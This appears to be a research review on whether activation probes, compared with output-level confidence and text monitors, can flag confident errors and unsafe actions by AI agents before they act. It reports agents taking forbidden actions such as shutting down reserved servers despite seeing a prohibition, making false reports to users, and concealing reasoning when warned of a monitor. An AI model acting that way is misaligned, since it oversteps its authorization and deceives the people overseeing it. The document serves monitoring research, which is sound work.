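Wang used four output-level scores. Three summarised the token probabilities in different ways, and the fourth compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model was asked whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on all four scores, with the same labels as the probe, reached 0.54 to 0.65. The probe beat it by 0.11 to 0.16, so the probe's lead does not come merely from training on labels. The probe beat the best single score by 0.13 to 0.15, and still by 0.11 to 0.13 when Wang lowered the threshold for confidence to six matching samples out of eight.

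The main probe was a logistic regression on activations two thirds of the way up the model, averaged over every token of the reasoning and the answer. For an agent, this probe would be run once the command is complete. A second probe used activations at only the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything, which corresponds to an agent's state before it acts. This probe kept most of the main probe's lead. The main probe scored 0.04 higher for Qwen and Gemma and not measurably higher for Llama.

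An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for these probes. Wang also trained a probe on the activations of a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, which was enough for the probe to reach an AUROC of 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. The probes on trained models scored 0.70 to 0.77, about 0.08 to 0.14 higher. This comparison is rough because the pilot set included unsure answers as well as confident ones.

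The best output-level scores did no better than the random network, so part of the probe's lead over those scores may come from the wording of the questions and answers. A text baseline could use the same wording, and the lack of one is the largest gap in Wang's otherwise careful study.

### Which errors the probe caught

FinQA records the calculation that leads to each correct answer, so Wang could use a program to sort the confident errors by type. The ranges cover the three models, except that the AUROCs in the last two rows exclude Llama, which made too few errors of those types.

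| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe | Output-level scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right figures, wrong calculation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| A needed figure missing from the reasoning | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Right size, wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong power of ten | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Refusal to answer | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

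The probe helped most when the model had copied the right figures but misused them, and when it had confused a rise with a fall. It helped less when the model had overlooked a figure or taken one from the wrong row or year. The output-level scores did about as well as the probe on errors of scale and refusals.

The output-level scores also performed better on unsure answers, where at least one sample gave a different answer. On FinQA, the probe clearly beat the combined scores on these answers only for Qwen. On TAT-QA, a smaller dataset of shorter questions about annual reports, the combined scores were ahead of the probe on these answers for all three models.

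On confident TAT-QA answers, the probe again beat the best single score, by 0.06 to 0.12. But each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors on this dataset, and for two of the three models the lead was within statistical uncertainty. Across both datasets, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-level scores, but the difference is well established only on FinQA.

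A probe trained on one dataset did not work well on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output-level scores, which needed no training. The questions in both datasets require calculations based on company reports, so the datasets are much more alike than two companies' databases are likely to be.

Wang also calculated how many errors a reviewer would find by using the probe's ranking. Of 1,000 unanimous FinQA answers from Qwen, about 230 would be wrong. A reviewer who checked the 50 answers that the probe ranked most suspicious would find about 40 errors, and one who checked 300 would find about 135. Both would find many more errors than they would by checking the same number of answers at random, but the larger review would still miss 40% of the confident errors.

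### Does the probe only recognise hard questions?

Wang's probe on the prompt alone did nearly as well as the probe on the whole answer. The model has written nothing at that point, so the probe may only be detecting how hard the question is. Hard questions lead to more wrong answers, including unanimous ones, so a probe that detects difficulty can score well without any information about the particular answer.

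In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this explanation on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs each token through its 48 layers four times. The model had to solve logic puzzles by using a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin did not restrict the test to confident answers, so the results concern what probes detect in general.

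In Kirin's earlier test, the probe used everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. An audit showed that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on this test, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

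The number of reasoning steps a question needs and the length of the prompt were together enough to reach 0.686. Kirin found this only after seeing the main result, and so ran a second test on 1,164 new questions, with the analysis fixed in advance and six features of the question added to the baseline. The improved baseline reached 0.681, the activations alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding activations therefore improved on the baseline by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), compared with an apparent gain of 0.243 in the first test. The two tests also combined the scores differently, so the drop is not an exact measure of how much of the signal was difficulty.

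The model had answered every question several times, so Kirin could remove difficulty as a factor by pairing a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. The probe therefore detected something other than difficulty in the first 48 tokens.

The signal was also detectable in the text, where a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the same pairs correctly. Much of the signal was correlated with timing. The wrong answer usually came sooner, and in the pairs where it did not, the probe did little better than chance. The within-question results were too uncertain to show any effect on school mathematics problems or on another version of the model.

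Wang's main comparison has no such control. Its baselines did not include features of the question, so question difficulty may account for part of the 0.70 to 0.77. Wang also could not have paired answers as Kirin did, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all eight times gives no right answer to pair with it. An agent that deletes the invoice table every time an operator reruns the step presents the same problem, so a researcher has to build a matched pair.

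### A readout that found no early warning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Wang about what activations reveal. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models, trained only to predict text, and to a version of each trained further as an assistant. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The assistant versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366.

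To find out where this confidence arises, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h⁽ˡ⁾ from an earlier layer l:

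p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))

W is the vocabulary matrix, and norm rescales the vector as the model does before its last step. The result is roughly what the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. The readout needs no additional training, so it can't pick up accidental patterns from a training set.

Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident right answers with 500 confident wrong ones from each assistant model they examined this way. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two highest logits stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers for both groups, then rose past 4 over the next three layers. The two curves overlapped closely, and the researchers concluded that there is no early warning sign of confident errors inside the model.

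That conclusion is broader than the method allows, because the logit lens only shows which word the activations favour. Suppose the activations were vectors of three numbers, and the vocabulary had two words, with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in W. Take a right answer with activations (3, 1, 1) and a wrong one with (3, 1, −1). Both vectors have the same length, so rescaling divides them by the same number, and both give the first word the same lead over the second. The logit lens therefore gives identical results for the two answers, even though a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would separate them.

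In a real model, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has entries, so such a difference would usually change some of the logits slightly. But the study looked for signs of error in the most likely token, the gap between the top two logits, and the spread of the probabilities. Small changes scattered over thousands of unlikely tokens would barely affect these measures. A probe can find such a pattern because it is trained on labeled examples. The study also tracked the rank of the correct answer's first token, which did differ between right and wrong answers, but a monitor can't use that rank without already knowing the correct answer.

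The paper's appendix contains evidence that this happened. Huang and colleagues trained probes at four layers of three versions of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.82. However, they describe a sample of 2,000 confident errors, while elsewhere in the paper they count only 97 for the base model and 1,480 for one of the other versions. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the probe results only weakly support Wang's result, but they do weaken the claim that activations don't distinguish the two kinds of answer.

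The same paper's results support using confidence as a baseline even when only high-confidence answers are kept. Among answers with a probability of 0.95 or above, that probability still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral and 0.72 in Qwen. The spread of the final token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Agreement among ten samples was close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.52, so it is an easy baseline for a probe to beat.

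### Detecting a bad input, predicting a bad answer

A probe can also succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems with two to four steps, such as working out a price, then a discount. At one step, they replaced the correct intermediate result in the conversation with a wrong one, as if the model had made a mistake. The wrong value might be one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The model then continued from that value. The researchers tested four small open models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode.

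A probe distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. It still scored above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training data. When Goel and colleagues used its score to predict whether the corruption would spoil the final answer, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

The detection result is less impressive than it looks because activations from the embedding layer, averaged over the prompt, already gave an AUROC of about 0.91. Each vector at that layer depends only on its own token, so the probe could achieve most of its performance by using which numbers and words were present. A calculator would also have caught the wrong values, and the study did not include a text baseline.

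The failed prediction is harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues trained their probe to detect corruption, not failure, and then used it to rank conversations that were all corrupted. The probe had already scored nearly all of them above its alarm threshold, so there was little reason to expect its ranking to match their outcomes.

The failure label is another problem. As the formula is written, a run counts as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of a problem and then got the corrupted version wrong. Problems the model got wrong both times go into the group meant to represent recovery. Without reasoning mode, the models solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, so most runs in that group would also have ended in wrong answers. Activations could therefore still predict failure despite the near-chance result. The result does show that a probe for a bad input may not predict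 what the model will do with it, which matters for any monitor trained to detect threats.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors either. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. The researchers do not report the error rates, so it is unclear how small a difference they could have detected.

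They also tried three ways to respond when the probe raised an alarm. The counts below are for Qwen2.5-3B and combine the results for the five types of error over 65 problems. A rescued answer was wrong without the intervention and right with it, and a broken answer was the reverse.

| Response to an alarm | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck its work | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
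| Sample several continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the previous step corrected the most wrong answers but spoiled nearly as many right ones. It worked well on wrong units, where it corrected seven answers and spoiled one, and badly on percentages taken of the wrong base, where it corrected two and spoiled four. Sampling several continuations was safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and spoiled none, but used about ten times the usual compute. These counts are too small to show that it is reliably safe.

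Redoing the step also cut the share of corrupted problems that set off the probe's alarm from almost all to between 32% and 39%, without a matching rise in accuracy. It removed the feature that the probe detects but not the cause of most wrong answers. If an operator corrects an agent and the alarm stops, the next action may therefore still be unsound.

### Confident errors about known facts

The model in an arithmetic chain may never have known the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors about facts that the model demonstrably knew. The researchers asked each trivia question six times in a plain format, taking the model's most probable answer once and a randomly sampled answer five times. A model counted as knowing a fact if all six answers were right. They then put the same question in a different setting and kept the cases where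 the model answered wrongly.

Neither of the two new settings contained false information about the answer. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob takes a hard test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by how much the meaning of sampled answers varied. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure.

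This threshold could be far below the filter's 90% in the database example. For Mistral-7B in the child setting, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The assistant version was worse, with about 20% of its errors having a probability of 0.9 or more.

Some facts seem especially prone to confident error. For the assistant version of Mistral on one question set, the certain errors in the two settings overlapped by 36% (the number common to both settings divided by the number found in either), compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. The Bob setting might also lead a model to imitate a mediocre student and give a wrong answer that fits the role, even though it could have given the right one.

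Simhi and colleagues found that filters based on certainty missed many of these errors, but they did not train probes to detect them. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a probe might have something to detect. When their models made confident errors on TriviaQA, which asks about fairly well-known facts, the first token of the correct answer typically still ranked fifth or sixth among all tokens. For obscure facts, it typically ranked 16th or 42nd, depending on the model. Errors made despite having the relevant knowledge may therefore give a probe more to detect than errors made without it, although neither study compared how well a probe detects the two.

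### From factual errors to unsafe actions

The FinQA study shows that a good within-confidence AUROC is possible, meaning that activations can rank cases a model treats as equally certain. It also gives a rough idea of how useful such a ranking would be for an agent. In the earlier example with 1,000 decisions, 40 of the 800 confident actions were unsafe, a rate of 5%, compared with 23% errors among Qwen's unanimous answers. If a probe for unsafe actions worked as well as Wang's did for Qwen, the strict setting, which flagged 5% of the financial answers, would catch about 7 of the 40 unsafe actions and raise about 10 false alarms. The loose setting, which flagged 30%, would catch 24 and raise about 163 false alarms. At the strict setting, four in five flagged financial answers were real errors, but only two in five flagged actions would be unsafe, because unsafe actions are rarer.

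Whether a probe for unsafe actions could work that well depends on why the agent acts unsafely. If the agent overlooked the note about the lawsuit, much as the models overlooked figures in a table, it would delete the invoices as it would anything else, and a probe would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a long and confusing file. Wang's probe had a smaller advantage on errors where the model overlooked figures than on errors where it had the right figures but misused them.

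The agent may instead have processed the note but failed to apply it when choosing a table. This resembles the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, since the model has the information and would use it in a different context. The prohibition might then be readable from the activations just before the deletion, even though it did not change the action.

The analogy between factual errors and unsafe actions is limited because factual errors are usually unknowing. A model that miscalculates a growth rate is not ignoring a correct rate that it knows. An agent that deletes the invoices, however, may know that it must not and do it anyway. Since the deletion does free up space, a probe for errors could classify it as correct. A probe for the prohibition might detect the violation easily, perhaps more easily than any of these probes detected a wrong sum, because the model would have represented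 the fact that makes the action unsafe.

A company can't rely on a probe trained on wrong answers to stop forbidden deletions. Wang's probe lost much of its accuracy when moved from one set of questions about company reports to another, and moving from wrong sums to forbidden actions changes both the material and the label the probe must predict. The company needs to train the probe on matched pairs of permitted and forbidden deletions.

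## Matched-pair experiments on agents' unsafe actions

Five searches of the main preprint server for computer science found no study that computes AUROC only among an agent's high-confidence actions. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a company blog or a journal could contain one. The experiments below all included actions at every level of confidence.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) studied a closely related problem in agents that call functions and write code. The agents' assessments of their own actions were least reliable when they were confident but wrong. The paper proposed using a small open model to compute the probability of the agent's action, because the companies that sell the largest models hide their token probabilities. This method doesn't use activations, and it predicts mistakes rather than harm.

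### One task in two versions

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, held the task fixed instead of the confidence. They built CAPE-Bench, a set of agent tasks that each have two versions differing only in one fact, which determines whether a critical action is authorized.

In one task, the user wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000. The agent finds that the bill is $8,240 and that shutting down a group of development servers would save $3,400, which is enough. It then looks up the servers' record. In the unauthorized version, the record shows that another team has reserved the servers for a customer demonstration and that nobody may stop them. In the authorized version, the agent may stop them. As with the invoice table, the forbidden action does what the user asked for.

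CAPE-Bench has 24 task templates in eight families, such as access rights, credentials and deletion. The tools are simulated, and the simulation records whether the agent took the critical action without authorization, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. Fayyazi and colleagues ran four open models on the benchmark. After reading the decisive fact, Gemma-4-26B acted against it in 13% of episodes, gpt-oss-20b in 5%, Muse-Glimmer-30B in 3% and Qwen3.8-27B in 2%.

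Both versions also use the same random seed, the number that determines how the model samples its tokens. The two episodes are therefore identical until the agent reads the decisive fact, and no monitor can tell them apart before then. The probes' AUROCs at that stage were 0.48 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This check is useful because probes can pick up unexpected cues. Fayyazi and colleagues found that activations contained information about the seeds themselves, so they scrambled the seeds and balanced them across the two versions.

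They read the activations at three moments:

- After the decisive fact. The agent has just read the record and has written nothing in response. The probe predicts whether it will violate the prohibition at any later point.
- Before the call. The agent has finished its reasoning for this step but has not begun the command. The probe predicts whether the command will be a violation.
- Before the final report. The agent is about to tell the user what it did. The probe predicts whether the report will be false.

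The prediction before the report comes too late to stop the action. On 1,081 episodes with a violation, it had an AUROC of 0.745.

### How the probe works

The probe is linear, like a logistic regression, but it finds its weights by a different method, called linear discriminant analysis:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average activation vector for violations and μ₀ is the average for safe cases. The matrix Σ describes how much each entry varies within a group and how the entries vary together. Suppose the vectors have two entries, and the average of each entry differs by 1 between the groups. Suppose also that the entries vary independently within each group, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/0.25, or 0.25 and 4. The second entry gets sixteen times the weight of the first because it varies less within each group, so a difference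 of 1 in that entry separates the groups more clearly.

With thousands of entries and far fewer examples, Σ is hard to estimate well, so Fayyazi and colleagues used shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. They trained separate probes at five depths between 50% and 90% of the way up the model and averaged the scores. They then froze the probes and tested them on new scenarios and seeds, though from the same 24 templates.

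For the prediction before the call, they compared violations with two kinds of safe action. One kind consists of actions by agents that had read the prohibition and respected it. A probe that detects only the prohibition in the text can't distinguish these from violations, because the prohibition is present in both groups. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which monitors trained to separate unsafe actions from everything else had mostly learned to detect that an attack was present.

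The other kind is the same critical action in the authorized version, which Fayyazi and colleagues call a hard negative. A probe that only detects an upcoming shutdown command will fail on these cases, because the command follows in both groups. This comparison is the closest to the two invoice deletions in the matched version of the database example.

They computed AUROC within each combination of model and template and then averaged the results, because violations are much more common in some templates than in others. Suppose agents violate in 90 of 100 episodes of one template and in 10 of 100 episodes of another. A probe that detects only the template would correctly rank 90 × 90 = 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs of one violating and one non-violating episode, and tie on another 1,800. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all episodes but 0.50 within each template.

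### Results at each moment

Fayyazi and colleagues compared the probe with two text baselines that had the same information up to the same moment. One was a classifier trained on word frequencies in everything the agent had read and written. The other was a language model, Qwen3.8, which estimated the chance of a violation from the history and the agent's reasoning, without training on the task.

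| Moment and comparison | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | not given |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | not given |
| Before the call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the call, against the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
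| Before the call, against both kinds of safe action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The language-model monitor scored only about a third of the cases, so its column isn't exactly comparable to the other two. The two rows for earlier actions also cover fewer episodes, because half of the violating agents took fewer than two other actions between reading the fact and violating it.

Just after the decisive fact appeared, the probe outperformed both baselines, and this advantage passed the tests that Fayyazi and colleagues had preregistered. But the probe's AUROC was only 0.58, close to the chance level of 0.5. Most violations came after at least one intervening action, and for those its AUROC was 0.55. When the violation was the very next action, the probe reached 0.73 and the language-model monitor 0.76. The agents may not yet have settled on an action when they read the record.

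As the agent wrote out its plan, the text classifier overtook the probe. Just before the call, the probe had a high overall AUROC of 0.94, but text monitors matched or slightly beat it. The probe did not pass the preregistered comparisons over all the safe actions. It led the trained classifier by 0.007, which is within statistical uncertainty, and trailed the language-model monitor by 0.022 on the cases that both had scored.

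The overall figure combines an easy comparison with a harder one. The easy one is separating a coming violation from some other step, such as opening a file. The probe was nearly perfect at this and clearly beat the trained text classifier. That advantage has limited value, because a moment later the command shows whether the agent is stopping servers or opening a file, and the software can still block it. The command doesn't show whether the agent has permission, which is the harder comparison. On that, the probe scored 0.92 and both text baselines scored about 0.95.

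The task was easy for the text baselines because the permission or its absence is written in the record that the agent read. In an earlier batch of episodes, the agents also mentioned authorization in some way in their reasoning for between 91% and 100% of violations, depending on the model. gpt-oss's reasoning plainly flagged a problem in 33% of its violations, and Muse's did in 76%.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether the probe would outperform the language-model monitor when agents hide their reasoning. They told agents that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions. At thresholds meant to give equal rates of false alarms, the language-model monitor still flagged 96% of the violating steps, compared with 85% for the probe. The probes gained an advantage under this pressure at predicting false reports, but that doesn't help to stop the action.

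At its preset threshold, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorized critical actions. If these rates carried over to the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the probe would catch 34 to 39 of the 40 confident unsafe actions. It would also raise 53 to 106 false alarms if all 760 confident safe actions were as hard to judge as an authorized shutdown, and fewer if most were routine. The probe would do far better than the factual-error probe, but in CAPE-Bench the agent has always read the decisive fact before it acts, and the probe was trained on other scenarios from the same templates.

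The pooled results also depend heavily on one model. Gemma-4 supplied 1,941 of the 3,085 violating episodes, while Qwen3.8 supplied 184.

### Families of tasks the probe has not seen

To test the probe on unfamiliar tasks, Fayyazi and colleagues left out one task family at a time, retrained the probe on the other seven, and tested it on the one left out. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing unsafe actions from the same actions when authorized fell from 0.90 to 0.81. This drop exceeded the 0.05 that they had decided in advance to count as no meaningful loss.

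The AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on deletion tasks, the family that includes cases like the invoice table, and from 0.97 to 0.64 on tasks with limits on cost or service levels. Those limits are budgets and targets rather than permissions, so a probe that has learned something like "this isn't allowed" may have little to detect when an agent overspends.

An AUROC of 0.81 on an unfamiliar family is well above chance and higher than the factual-error probes reached even on familiar questions. But it is a weak argument for reading activations, because the language-model monitor, which had no training on any family, reached 0.95 on the cases it scored. For a new kind of task, a monitor that needs no training examples has a clear advantage in accuracy, if not in cost.

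### From all violations to the confident ones

Fayyazi and colleagues did not measure the agents' confidence, but their results do limit how badly the probe could perform among confident actions. Let A be the AUROC over all pairs of a violation and an authorized action, and let f be the share of those pairs in which both actions are confident. Write A_c for the AUROC among these confident pairs, which is the within-confidence AUROC, and A_r for the AUROC among the rest. Then

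A = f · A_c + (1 − f) · A_r

Since A_r cannot exceed 1,

A_c ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / f

In the worst case, every pair that the probe ranks wrongly is a confident pair. Even then, the probe ranks most confident pairs correctly if such pairs are common.

| Share of violations and of authorized actions above the threshold | f | Lowest possible A_c if A = 0.916 | Lowest possible A_c if A = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
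| 90% of each | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 80% of each | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 50% of each | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

If the agents were confident before at least 80% of both their violations and their authorized actions, the probe must have separated the confident violations from the confident authorized actions with an AUROC of at least 0.87 on familiar templates. These shares would have to hold within each model and template, because the AUROC was computed within each. If fewer than about 41% of each group were confident, the bound falls below 0.5, which is chance level, and is uninformative.

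The applicable row depends on whether the agent is asked if the action will work or if it is permitted. In one episode, Muse noted in its reasoning that the record didn't allow the shutdown and that the policy required permission, then ran the command anyway. If Muse had been asked how confident it was that the shutdown was permitted, it might well have given a low number, and the violation would then not count as a confident one.

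The same bound applies to any monitor. If 80% of the actions in each group are confident, the language-model monitor, with an overall AUROC of 0.949, must have an AUROC of at least 0.92 among confident actions. The calculation therefore suggests that confident violations of this kind are detectable, but it does not show that the probe detects them better than a careful reader of the text would.

### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

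In CAPE-Bench, the signal was strong even when the agent was about to act against the prohibition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch between signal and action directly in *Says Block, Still Acts* by comparing how a model judges an action with how it chooses one.

The researchers presented each scenario in two ways. In the first, the model judged a proposed tool call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the second, the model received the same facts and a set of candidate tool calls, and the researchers measured which call it preferred. They focused on calls that the software would carry out but that the stated policy forbids. Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B each sometimes judged correctly in the first version that a call should be blocked, yet preferred that call to the alternatives in the second.

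No model actually ran a command. Chen and colleagues measured preference with a margin:

m = ℓ(target) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a call, and the sum runs over the alternatives. If the forbidden call has ℓ = −0.5 and two alternatives have −1 and −2, the sum is 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503. Its logarithm is −0.69, so the margin is 0.19, and the model prefers the forbidden call.

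The researchers then trained a probe to separate permitted calls from forbidden ones, using activations from the judgment version at the last token of the prompt. They applied it without retraining to activations from the action version, where its AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. The test scenarios came from types of rule absent from the training data and used different wording and tool names. The researchers had also removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK.

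So the information that makes an action unsafe was still present when the models chose what to do, in a form similar enough for a probe trained on judgments to find. This is evidence against the idea that an agent acts unsafely because the prohibition has faded from its activations by the time it acts. If the same holds for the database agent, a company could train a probe by asking a model to judge many actions, without waiting for the agent to commit violations.

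The three figures are probably somewhat too high, because each comes from the layer that did best, as Chen and colleagues note. The set contained only 120 scenarios, 30 of which were held out for testing. Removing giveaway words also doesn't establish that the results beat a text baseline, because the prompt still contained the policy and the facts. The AUROCs cover all the held-out scenarios, not only those in which the model preferred the forbidden call. The study could have used the margin m, a kind of output-level confidence, to examine strongly preferred unsafe calls separately, but its main results do not include that comparison.

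A second set of experiments tested whether the judgment influences the choice. For each model, the researchers found a direction in the activations that moves the judgment towards BLOCK and another that moves the choice away from the forbidden call. They added each direction to the activations at the same strength while the model was choosing. The first direction had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice as the second.

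The researchers also put both steps into one text, in which the model first judged the call and later chose an action. Pushing the activations strongly towards BLOCK at the judgment step changed the later choice no more than a random push did. This result is less striking because the researchers kept the written word BLOCK in every condition, and the model could read it when choosing. When they let the written judgment vary between ALLOW and BLOCK in Mistral, the choice also changed strongly.

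A monitor can use a signal in the activations to detect that an action is forbidden, even if the signal doesn't control the action. But when the link between judgment and action is weak, a high probe score isn't evidence that the agent will hold back, and training a model to judge actions better may not improve its behavior.

### A signal missing from a guard model's verdict

The probes so far read the agent's own activations, but *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied guard models, which are separate language models that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. Its pairs were matched more strictly than CAPE-Bench's. In each pair, all the messages and the final tool call were identical, character for character. The only difference was that one version had some information removed from the description of the called tool, and that version counted as unsafe.

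The researchers scored each version of a pair by subtracting the guard model's logit for "safe" from its logit for "unsafe", then counted how often the unsafe version scored higher. Three guard models did no better than chance, and some did worse. On other pairs, in which one conversation contained openly harmful content, all three were above 0.7 on the same measure.

Jiao and Anderson then measured the same models' activations at the last token of each version. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the safe versions from the average for the unsafe versions to get a direction. They then scored both versions in each new pair by how far their activations lay along that direction. At the best layers, the unsafe version scored higher in 94% of pairs for the guards and 98% for general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last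 layer, from which the model produces its label.

As a control, they removed the same kind of information from a tool that the agent never called. The ranking then fell almost to chance, so the direction does not simply respond to any missing text in the prompt. It could still respond to a short or incomplete description of the tool in use. Calling a tool with an incomplete description is also a narrow kind of unsafe action, very different from deleting a table that a note says to keep.

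The figures of 0.94 and 0.98 also can't be compared directly with an AUROC, because each unsafe case is ranked only against its own safe twin. Suppose the unsafe and safe versions score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.3 and 0.2 in another. The ranking within pairs is perfect, but the unsafe case at 0.3 scores below the safe case at 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor in use scores each case without its twin, so it needs to rank unsafe cases above safe ones across different pairs.

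All of these measurements come from finished trajectories, which record everything the agent read and did, including the final call. They show that a model's activations can contain safety information that is missing from its output, which answers half of the question about the two deletions. They do not show that activations can signal an unsafe action before the agent writes the command. Even a guard that checked each command before the software ran it would have the written command as input, along with everything that came before it.

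Jiao and Anderson also built a guard, TACIT, from probes of this kind and tested it on six benchmarks of agent trajectories. They measured performance by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. A simple probe on the small model Qwen3-4B scored 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard model. When they tested the probe on each benchmark after leaving it out of training, the average dropped to 62.6, compared with 61.1 for the open guard. On TraceSafe, the source of the matched pairs, the probe's score fell from 77.5 to 41.7, below the 48.2 scored by another guard model, Llama Guard 3.

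Fully retraining the same model on the same data to give its verdict in words worked about as well as the refined versions of the probe. A guard can therefore be trained to separate most of these cases in its output. Existing guards seem to fail largely because they were trained on chat messages, rather than because only activations can reveal the difference.

### Probes for success and for wrong tool calls

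Probes that predict whether an agent will succeed are a useful comparison for these results, because researchers have tested them directly against output-level confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) ran three open coding models on shell commands, database queries and Python programs, with up to ten steps per task. Automatic checks decided whether each run had succeeded.

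Their probe averaged the final layer's activations at the end of each command over the whole run and used the result to predict success. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on the average token probability. A stronger output-level method, which tracks how token probabilities change over the run, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.80. The probe beat the stronger method in eight of the nine combinations, by 0.03 to 0.14.

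For DeepSeek-Coder, the smallest of the three models, the token-probability score was close to chance on all three types of task, while the probe scored between 0.65 and 0.79. The probe must have used something other than this kind of confidence, or it would also have scored close to chance. This gives some reason to expect that a probe could tell unsafe actions from safe ones among confident cases, but Mammen and colleagues did not test that.

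It is less clear what else the probe used. One possible cue is the output of the agent's commands, including any error messages, which the agent has read by the end of a run. This output reveals a good deal about whether the agent is succeeding, but the study had no baseline that used it. Task difficulty is another possible cue. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, so that a probe can't rely on difficulty or run length. Mammen and colleagues couldn't do this because they ran each model once per task and always took the most probable token.

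Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*. They ran three open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with and without attacks hidden in the task material. A tool call counted as wrong if it didn't match the benchmark's reference answer. They trained probes on runs without attacks, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

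The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. Those for token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities were while it wrote the call, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and were higher than the probe's in all twelve combinations of model and condition. The difference was statistically significant in only one, in which an attack tried to override the system's instructions and the AUROC of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's probe fell to 0.43. Entropy also had an advantage because it was computed from the call itself, while the probe used activations from before the model wrote the call.

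Several choices may have limited the probes' performance. There were only 1,027 training examples across the three models, and most predictions came from probes trained on a single step number, which leaves very few examples for each probe. The probes also used only the last layer, and Jiao and Anderson found that the signal in their own study weakened towards the end of the model. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering models away from forbidden tool calls, also trained probes at the last token of the input, to find the layer that best predicts violations. In three models, that layer was between just over halfway and about five sixths of the way through the model.

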